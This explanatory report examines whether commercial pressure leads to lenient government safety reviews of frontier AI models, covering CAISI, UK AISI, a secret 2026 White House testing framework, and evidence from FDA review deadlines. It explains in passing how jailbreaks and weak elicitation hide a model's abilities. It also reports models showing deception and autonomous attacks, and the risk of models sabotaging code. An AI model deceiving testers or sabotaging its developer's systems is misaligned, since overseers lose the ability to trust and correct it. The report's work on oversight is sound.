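# Commercial incentives for lenient government safety reviews of AI models, and whether voluntary collaborative testing can resist them

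## How governments review AI models before release

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a public body that tests powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before their developers release them. The testing is voluntary, meaning that no law requires it and a company may decline or end it. It is also collaborative, in that the company supplies access, information and staff time, and the testers share their findings so that the company can fix faults. But the company earns money by releasing the model, and a bad finding can cost it weeks of sales. A recurring policy question is whether developers therefore have commercial reasons to prefer an easy review, and whether a reviewer who needs the company's permission can resist the resulting pressure. Regulators of finance, chemicals, aviation, medicines and nuclear power faced versions of this problem long before AI model testing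 began.

"Government review" means any assessment of a model by a public body, even if that body cannot delay or block the release. Public bodies that review AI models usually have no power to do either.

### What testers look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by late 2026. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and they have chosen different ones. State laws in California, New York and Illinois base theirs on the computing power used in training, as the law firm Mintz (2026) points out; California's figure is 10^26 arithmetical operations. The federal government bases its threshold on results from secret tests of hacking ability. A small model trained intensively on computer code could pass the hacking threshold while staying well below the computing one.

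Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. Governments worry most about models that could help someone break into computer systems, or make a pathogen or a chemical weapon. In 2025, the Commerce Department set the American testers' mandate, telling them to focus on "demonstrable risks" and listing cybersecurity and biosecurity first, according to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US innovation policy.

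The simplest tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the government testers, to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but they are a poor guide to how much a real attacker would gain. For hacking, testers can run a more realistic test by giving the model a practice network to attack and watching how far it gets. In biology and chemistry, testers can't let the model complete the harmful task, so they try to estimate "uplift", which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. In one design, testers give two groups of novices the same laboratory problem, let only one group use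 the model, and compare the groups' success.

The best way to measure uplift is still unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, issued draft guidance on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that US agencies now use for advanced AI.

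Safeguards are measures meant to stop a capable model from giving dangerous help. They include training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and closing the accounts of users who misuse it. They also make it harder to measure what the model can do. If a tester asks a finished model how to make a nerve agent, it will probably refuse, and the tester won't learn whether it could have answered. That ability still matters because users find "jailbreaks", wordings that get round the refusal, and a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) could train the refusals away.

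Testers therefore ask for a version with its safeguards weakened or missing. Developers "frequently" supply one to the American testers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of three agreements in May 2026. Testing this version lets them estimate the most harm the model could do if misused. They then need to test the version meant for customers separately to find out how much skill and time it takes to break the safeguards. A developer can defend a release by arguing that the model would be little help to an attacker even if it never refused. If the developer can't show that, it has to show that attackers cannot get that help, and the case for release then depends heavily on the safeguards.

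The reliability of either kind of test depends on how well testers draw out the model's best performance. This work, called "elicitation", includes giving the model suitable software tools, trying different instructions and allowing repeated attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Much of the bargaining between testers and developers is over what good elicitation requires, such as days of access, technical help and permission to use the model heavily.

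### CAISI

The American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, with an initial budget of $10 million, and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and made it industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. According to SSTI, its tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report calls it CAISI.

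On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change of approach for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to bring them into line with the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy.

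The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and do research with the developers. By the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST listed the agreements' purposes as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and the state of international competition. Specialists from other agencies may take part in tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

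The May agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, whereas the 2025 mandate referred to unclassified evaluations. Testers checking whether a model could help with a weapon may need to ask questions whose correct answers are state secrets. However, classified testing also means that fewer people can see the results.

CAISI has no regulatory authority, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company. If its staff find a serious fault, they can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer decides what to do.

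The government has varied in how much it tells the public about these reviews. The web page carrying the May announcement disappeared within a week, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to a Reuters story published by ARY News as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The following month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. This account, from Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, is second-hand. NIST later posted an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, so the instruction either allowed exceptions or did not last. In November, the Associated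 Press reported in a story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### UK AISI

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It evaluates advanced models, researches how to make them safe and keeps ministers informed. Like CAISI, it is not a regulator, and it has no power to stop a release.

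UK AISI's testing depends on developers' consent. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, write that UK AISI works with leading developers to test frontier models for safety and security risks before deployment. They call the arrangement "currently voluntary" and consider the government's role more institutionalised than in the 2026 American framework. UK AISI publishes some of its findings. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in summer 2026 UK AISI warned in a test report that leading models had shown deception and autonomous attacks of a kind not seen before.

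The two institutes sometimes test models together. They first did so in 2024, when they evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and NIST has since reported another joint exercise.

### The executive order of June 2026

American policy on testing has changed direction more than once. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from leading developers to test their systems before release, and later that year it ordered companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. He withdrew a draft of a new order amid concerns about American competitiveness, then signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026.

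Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. For example, it calls for a clearinghouse where the Treasury, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure share the software flaws they find and coordinate repairs. In section 3, which covers the review of frontier models, the president gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a secret test and a voluntary procedure to go with it.

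The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a given model has reached that level, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". CAISI is not named, but its parent, NIST, has a consulting role through the commerce secretary. Section 3 does not mention biological or chemical weapons, so those tests are still left to CAISI's own agreements.

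The voluntary procedure starts while a model is still in development, when the developer may ask the government whether the model counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a hospital or bank could use a model to look for security flaws in its own systems before criminals have the same tool.

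The 30-day window in the order ends on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe it as 30 days before public release, but the general public may have to wait longer. The order sets no minimum, so a developer who offered the government three days would still comply.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The order has no penalty for developers who don't take part, and no provision for what should happen when a test goes badly. Levi and colleagues still warned their clients that a company outside the scheme could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a briefing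 from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, presented early engagement as an opportunity, since it may help a company shape the network of partners and build credibility with the security agencies.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, according to Forlini's Fortune article *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish the text, and only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework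 under wraps* (2026). The order had made the benchmarking process classified, but not the framework.

People who knew of the discussions disclosed some of the contents. The tests assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Open models are exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Anyone can download and modify the weights of these models, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. Gao added that officials had said the exemption applied for the time being, and that the White House had not put any single agency in charge. Later in August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The NSA has a key role in the programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026,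 *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

As of early November 2026, the White House had not published its framework for testing AI models. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, and it sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 30 October the government answered that it would release nothing, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index of withheld material covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary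 AI Framework for Covered Models", according to a Bot Mutiny blog post, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government's grounds for withholding that document include national security.

Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. So many or all of the partners seem to be the developers' own customers, whom officials then approve. The earliest message predates the framework by five weeks.

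That fits what the companies were doing at the time. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case, according to Gao. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Forlini reported that in June the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which in effect took them off the market, and that officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. Export controls are a separate legal power outside the voluntary framework.

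The table sets out the terms of each review as far as they are public.

| Who tests | What they may see | For how long | Who learns the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US), by agreement with each developer | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No period announced | The developer and other federal agencies; the public in some cases | The developer may fix the fault; CAISI cannot delay the release |
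| UK AISI, by agreement with each developer | Unreleased models that developers choose to share | No period set by law | The developer and the British government; the public for some tests | The developer may fix the fault; UK AISI cannot delay the release |
| NSA and other US agencies, under the June 2026 order | Closed models, tested for hacking ability; early access to those designated as covered | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Nothing specified in the order, which authorises no licensing; the framework's terms are secret |

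## What makes a safety review lenient

A lenient review is one that a dangerous model is likely to pass. A model is dangerous here if releasing it as planned would do the kind of harm the review exists to prevent. CAISI and UK AISI have no power to fail a model, so a model passes their reviews if the developer releases it with the danger still in place, whether the testers missed the danger or the developer ignored their finding. Leniency is therefore a probability, the share of dangerous models that pass, and it depends on the developer's response as well as the testers' skill.

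### Five ways to weaken a review

A review can be lenient even if everyone involved is honest and competent. This probably happens most easily when the scope is narrow, since testers rarely find what they aren't looking for. A model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen could pass the White House framework's hacking tests, though another review might catch it. Scope also includes which models are tested (the framework exempts open ones) and how they are set up for testing. A model that is harmless when answering questions in a chat window may be dangerous when given a command line and a day to work.

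A short review period reduces the number of tests and changes which ones get done. A benchmark can run overnight, but an uplift trial needs volunteers, a laboratory and usually a few weeks. Reviewers therefore drop uplift trials first when the schedule tightens, even though these trials come closer to measuring the real danger.

Testers with plenty of time can still have too little access to the model. The developer may offer only the finished product with its safeguards on, cap the number of queries, or not provide the tools that bring out the model's best performance. Outsiders will find this hard to spot, because a test that fails to bring out a strong model's abilities produces much the same report as a good test of a weak model.

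The fourth way is to set a low pass mark, which in a test for dangerous abilities means tolerating a lot of dangerous ability. A review can be lenient in this way even if the testing is excellent. The framework's hacking threshold is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it is too high to catch much. Reviewers who choose the mark after seeing the results can always find one that the model meets.

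Finally, a review can be lenient because its findings have no consequences, and the June 2026 order attaches none. Publishing the findings can partly make up for this, because customers, insurers and legislators can react to a bad result even when the reviewer can't, and other experts can check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order, warns against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". It is reasonable to withhold a full account of how a model helped with a weapon, since that would help someone build one, but a reviewer could still publish how long the testers had, which version they saw and whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

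Strength in one of these respects doesn't make up for weakness in another. Testers with unlimited access are still constrained if they have only two days, and an excellent test has little effect if the developer can ignore the report.

A fast or friendly review is lenient only if its speed or friendliness makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. If a model can't do the easiest tasks on a hacking benchmark, even with good tools and many attempts, an afternoon may be enough to clear it. If testers tell the developer about a jailbreak and the model passes after a fix that works, the pass is correct, and the friendly exchange made the model safer.

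Lenient reviews are hard to tell apart from correct approvals of safe models. Strict reviewers should also pass every safe model, so a long run of passes may mean that the reviewers are lenient or that the developers are careful. Telling which requires knowing how the reviewers treat dangerous models. The most direct check would be to give them a model already known to have a dangerous ability, without telling them, and see whether they notice.

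### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended practice network, in 2% of attempts. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.98. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each attempt. For 50 attempts:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts, testers who try 50 times have a 36% chance of seeing no success, and could honestly report that the model never managed the task. With 150 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%.

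By the same calculation, testers who see no successes in n attempts can rule out (with 95% confidence) only success rates above roughly 3/n, which is 6% after 50 attempts and 2% after 150. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts. Whether such low rates matter depends on the task. A hacker who can easily let the model try a thousand times, and who doesn't mind setting off alarms, should expect about 20 successes from a model with a 2% rate. Someone following the model's instructions in a laboratory, where each failure uses up weeks and materials, gets far fewer chances.

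Access to better tools can matter more than the number of attempts. If better tools would raise the model's success rate from 2% to 10%, 50 attempts with them would miss the ability only 0.5% of the time, compared with about 5% for 150 attempts without them. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which can understate the chance of a miss. If 150 attempts use the same instructions and lack the same tool, they may all fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one attempt.

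The pass mark can undo all this work. Suppose testers make 150 attempts and fail a model only if it succeeds in more than 5% of them (at least eight). A model with a 2% success rate will then pass about 99% of the time. That pass mark is lenient only if a 2% success rate is dangerous.

### What a pass is worth

Someone deciding whether to trust a model that has passed a review wants to know how likely it is to be dangerous anyway. This probability can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, which is easiest to follow with counts. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and 900 are safe, a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any review.

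Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A fairly strict review catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It passes 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (20 in 830). A lenient review catches 10% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 1% of the safe ones. It passes 90 dangerous models and 891 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 9.2% chance of being dangerous (90 in 981), only slightly below the 10% chance before testing.

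The table also includes a case in which the testers are strict but the developer acts on only half of their adverse findings, whether or not those findings are correct.

| Review | Dangerous models passed, of 100 | Safe models passed, of 900 | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Strict | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Strict, but the developer acts on half the findings | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
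| Lenient | 90 | 891 | 9.2% |

These results depend on the ratio of the share of dangerous models that pass to the share of safe models that pass. The odds that a passed model is dangerous equal the odds before the review multiplied by this ratio. The ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for the strict review and 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, for the lenient one. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

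A review is a rubber stamp when this ratio is close to 1, meaning that safe and unsafe products pass at nearly the same rate. People then learn almost nothing from an approval. The overall pass rate is a poor guide to whether a review is a rubber stamp. The lenient review above passes 98% of models, but so would a perfect review if only 2% of models were dangerous. A reviewer who failed half of all models by tossing a coin would look very tough, but people would learn nothing about a model's safety from its approval.

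Failing an occasional model also proves less about a review than it seems to. The lenient review fails 19 of the 1,000 models, and 10 of those are dangerous, a slightly higher proportion than the strict review's 80 out of 170. A developer could cite those 10 as evidence that the reviewers are serious, but the lenient review passes the other 90 dangerous models.

### Drug-review deadlines and user fees

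The calculations above assume that reviewers with less time catch less. Decades of American drug approval records can be used to test this, because Congress set deadlines for the reviewers in 1992.

For two decades before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding on a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Act, drug companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would aim to decide nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for important new treatments ("priority" drugs) and twelve months for other drugs, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and that the law didn't compel the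 FDA to meet the deadlines. But missing them could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff.

When the law passed, its opponents warned that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied the deadlines instead. With Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, he collected the approval times of all "new molecular entities" (drugs whose active ingredient is new to the market) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of approvals, and then compared the later safety records of drugs approved just before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that the drugs approved just before a deadline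 had more safety problems.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said the agency's data differed considerably from the study's, and that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). If so, approval just before the deadline is normal, and the comparison group needs explaining. Carpenter admitted some of the mistakes the FDA had identified, but said the agency's own records also contained errors. In the corrected figures, the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter maintained that the study's conclusion still held.

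In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a larger dataset, first examining when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely approval was, given that it hadn't come yet. After Congress introduced the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and its likelihood then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines, approval in the sixth month had been unusually rare. For standard drugs, approval was most likely in the twelfth month under the twelve-month deadline and in the tenth after Congress shortened the deadline to ten, a shift that is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

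The safety results are less certain. Carpenter and his colleagues studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn from the market for safety reasons. The researchers suspected that the problems arose late in the review, when reviewers ran short of time to deliberate and decide how to warn doctors about risks.

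An obvious rival explanation is that reviewers approve easy drugs early and spend the whole review period on those with awkward safety data. Those drugs would have more trouble later even if nobody had hurried. The adjustments help only to the extent that they capture what made a drug awkward. FDA staff made this argument in a formal comment on the 2012 paper. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they called clear errors in the data, accounted for other plausible explanations, and found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The FDA has an interest in that answer, but it had also been right about some of the errors in 2008.

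Later work has mostly supported some kind of link. A study in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised on a BMJ blog, followed about 220 new medicines for a median of 11.7 years. Seventy-one of them had at least one new safety problem, such as a boxed warning or a withdrawal. The 52 medicines approved within 60 days of their deadline had such problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. But medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of those with longer reviews, presumably because many of the faster reviews were for drugs with clear evidence behind them. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from a total review time unless they know how hard the case was.

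*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that, in data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals fell in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also peaked, though less sharply, at the ends of months and before national holidays. No official rule would produce that pattern, and Cohen, Gurun and Li think regulators were trying to finish pending work before these dates. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported harms, including deaths, even after adjusting for the type of disease and other differences. The December drugs did not look chemically or functionally harder to review, and the American data showed no sign that companies had timed their applications for the end of the year.

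Cohen and his co-authors suggest that hurried regulators tend to approve drugs rather than reject them because approvals are easy to count and both companies and patient groups push for them, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. They roughly estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They don't claim that slower review would necessarily be better overall. If regulators are normally too cautious, rushing could help by getting useful drugs to patients sooner, and the data don't measure that benefit.

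### What the drug evidence means for a 30-day review

The user-fee deadlines ran from six months to a year, so these results don't directly show what happens in a 30-day review. The closest drug parallel is the FDA's "national priority vouchers" programme, announced in June 2025, which aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, the agency awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026. The programme saved eight months or more for several of them. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the FDA has now shelved the programme, which the health department disputes.

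Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs until 2025, told an industry meeting that two months was too short for a thorough review, comparing it with the seven to twelve years that companies take to develop a drug (Eglovitch, *DIA*, 2026). Officially, the scientific standard was unchanged and the usual FDA centre kept the final decision, but the Associated Press reported that staff working on one anti-obesity pill heard they could skip certain steps to meet the timetable. The agency did delay two of the fast reviews after its scientists raised concerns, one of them about a patient's death, according to Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026). It is too early to know whether the 12 approvals were sound, because the first safety problem in the *JAMA* study took a median of 4.2 years to appear.

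Thirty days is not necessarily too short to test an AI model, because software tests can run in parallel. With enough computing power, 3,000 attempts at a hacking task might take less time than 50 would on a single machine. A month could be ample for that but far too short for a laboratory trial with human volunteers. But AI testers start with less evidence than drug reviewers do. A drug company hands over years of clinical trial results, gathered under rules that the FDA enforces, and the reviewers mainly check them. AI testers have to produce much of their own evidence within the 30 days.

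The two systems also differ in what happens when a review runs late. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the June 2026 order, the developer can release the model on the planned date even if testing is only half finished. Deadline pressure may tempt drug reviewers to approve a drug too soon, but a dangerous AI model can be released just because its testers were slow.

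Cohen and his co-authors propose, among other remedies for rushed drug approvals, a "holding tank" in which some of the drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before the final go-ahead. The power to postpone two voucher reviews served a similar purpose at the FDA. CAISI can't hold a model back, but it can keep testing after release. If it finds a problem in the sixth week, a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it, but it would be too late to do that with an open model.

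## Why a company selling a model might want a lenient review

The argument that developers prefer a lenient review has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Delaying a release costs the developer revenue and market position.
2. An approval has commercial and legal value even if the review behind it was poor.
3. If a dangerous model gets through, much of the harm falls on people other than the developer.
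4. The developer can influence the review.
5. So the developer gains by making the review easier.

"Gains" here means profits. Managers and staff may care about safety for its own sake, and some clearly do, but the argument is about their financial incentives. The premises show only that a lenient review benefits the developer financially. The conclusion also requires those benefits to exceed what the developer would lose if a dangerous model passed the review.

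### What a delay costs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to disclose its accounts. Its revenue was $17 billion in the three months to 30 September, or about $185 million a day, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, which is still about 14% a month. If a delay set back a company growing at that rate by a month, it would earn about 12% less in every later month until growth levelled off.

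Many of a company's costs continue while its model is under review. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion comes to about $190 million a day, slightly more than the company was taking in. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term rentals of computing power.

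Market position is harder to measure. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, a reduction that Nolan thinks may reflect competitors' lower prices. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's share prospectus, connects the slower growth with a period when Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality. Selling shares may add to the pressure. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, even if Anthropic had been right to wait.

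However, a review sets the developer back only by the days it adds to the schedule. Government testers can work while the company runs its own tests and prepares the launch, and the company still earns money from older models in the meantime. It can also keep using the unreleased model internally, for example to help build the next one.

Export controls kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market for about two weeks in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), the one accidental experiment so far in how a delay affects a developer. In the second quarter, which included those weeks, revenue grew by 144% and the company made an operating profit of $974 million. Revenue might have grown faster without the controls, so this doesn't prove that the interruption did little financial harm, but any harm was too small to stand out in the quarterly totals. The danger for a developer is that a rival may release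 something better during the delay, and it can't know beforehand whether that will happen.

### What an approval is worth

Few customers can test a model for dangerous hacking or biological abilities, so they have to rely on someone else's judgment. Anthropic's disputes with the US government suggest how much an official judgment can matter to customers. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warned that government measures could do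 "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026).

If official disapproval can drive customers away even when the company later wins in court, official approval can presumably attract them even when the testing was thin. This is only an inference, because the February dispute was about military use, not a failed safety test. Approval may also bring more direct rewards. For example, lawyers have told clients to expect better standing in government contracting if they take part in the June 2026 scheme.

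The legal value of an approval probably depends more on how thorough the review was. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device protected its maker from many injury claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused that protection for a device cleared through a quicker route, in which the FDA mainly checked that the device was equivalent to an older one. The Court noted that a full review took about 1,200 hours and the quicker one about 20.

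CAISI tests models under agreements with developers, not under a statute like the one in those cases, so passing its tests gives a developer no comparable immunity. A developer could still try to use a test as evidence that it took reasonable care.

An easy approval helps sell a model only while buyers can't tell it was easy. If approved models cause harm, buyers will trust the approval less, though this will happen more slowly if the pass mark is secret. A developer with an unusually safe model, by contrast, wants a review that its competitors might fail, because otherwise buyers can't tell that its model is safer.

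### Who bears the harm

If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company that made it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. Courts can correct this by making the company pay, but only up to what the company owns. As the legal scholar Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, any further harm costs it nothing, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to take care. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry.

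A company can underinvest in safety even when nobody outside the market gets hurt. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then negotiates a fee for using the AI model, adds safety training of its own, and competes for customers. In the basic version, only these businesses bear the losses from accidents, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

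A safer model saves the businesses money, so they will pay more for it, but bargaining splits the saving between them and the provider. Suppose safety work would cost the provider $10 million and save the businesses $15 million. If the provider can recover only half the saving through higher fees, it would get back only $7.5 million, so it would not do the work. The competing businesses, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because each gains customers at the others' expense by making its own chatbot safer.

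Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The result probably applies even more strongly to catastrophes, because victims who never bought anything from the provider can't offer to pay it more for a safer model.

Some flaws do hurt the developer first. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. The company has told investors that models pursuing unintended goals could undermine that work or put vulnerabilities into its systems. A developer therefore has a strong selfish reason to check whether its model sabotages code, and a weaker one to check whether the model could help a stranger grow a pathogen. Government testers spend much of their effort on misuse by strangers, where the developer itself has the least at stake.

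### How much influence the company has

Because the testing is voluntary, a developer can bargain over how much access, help and time the testers get. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

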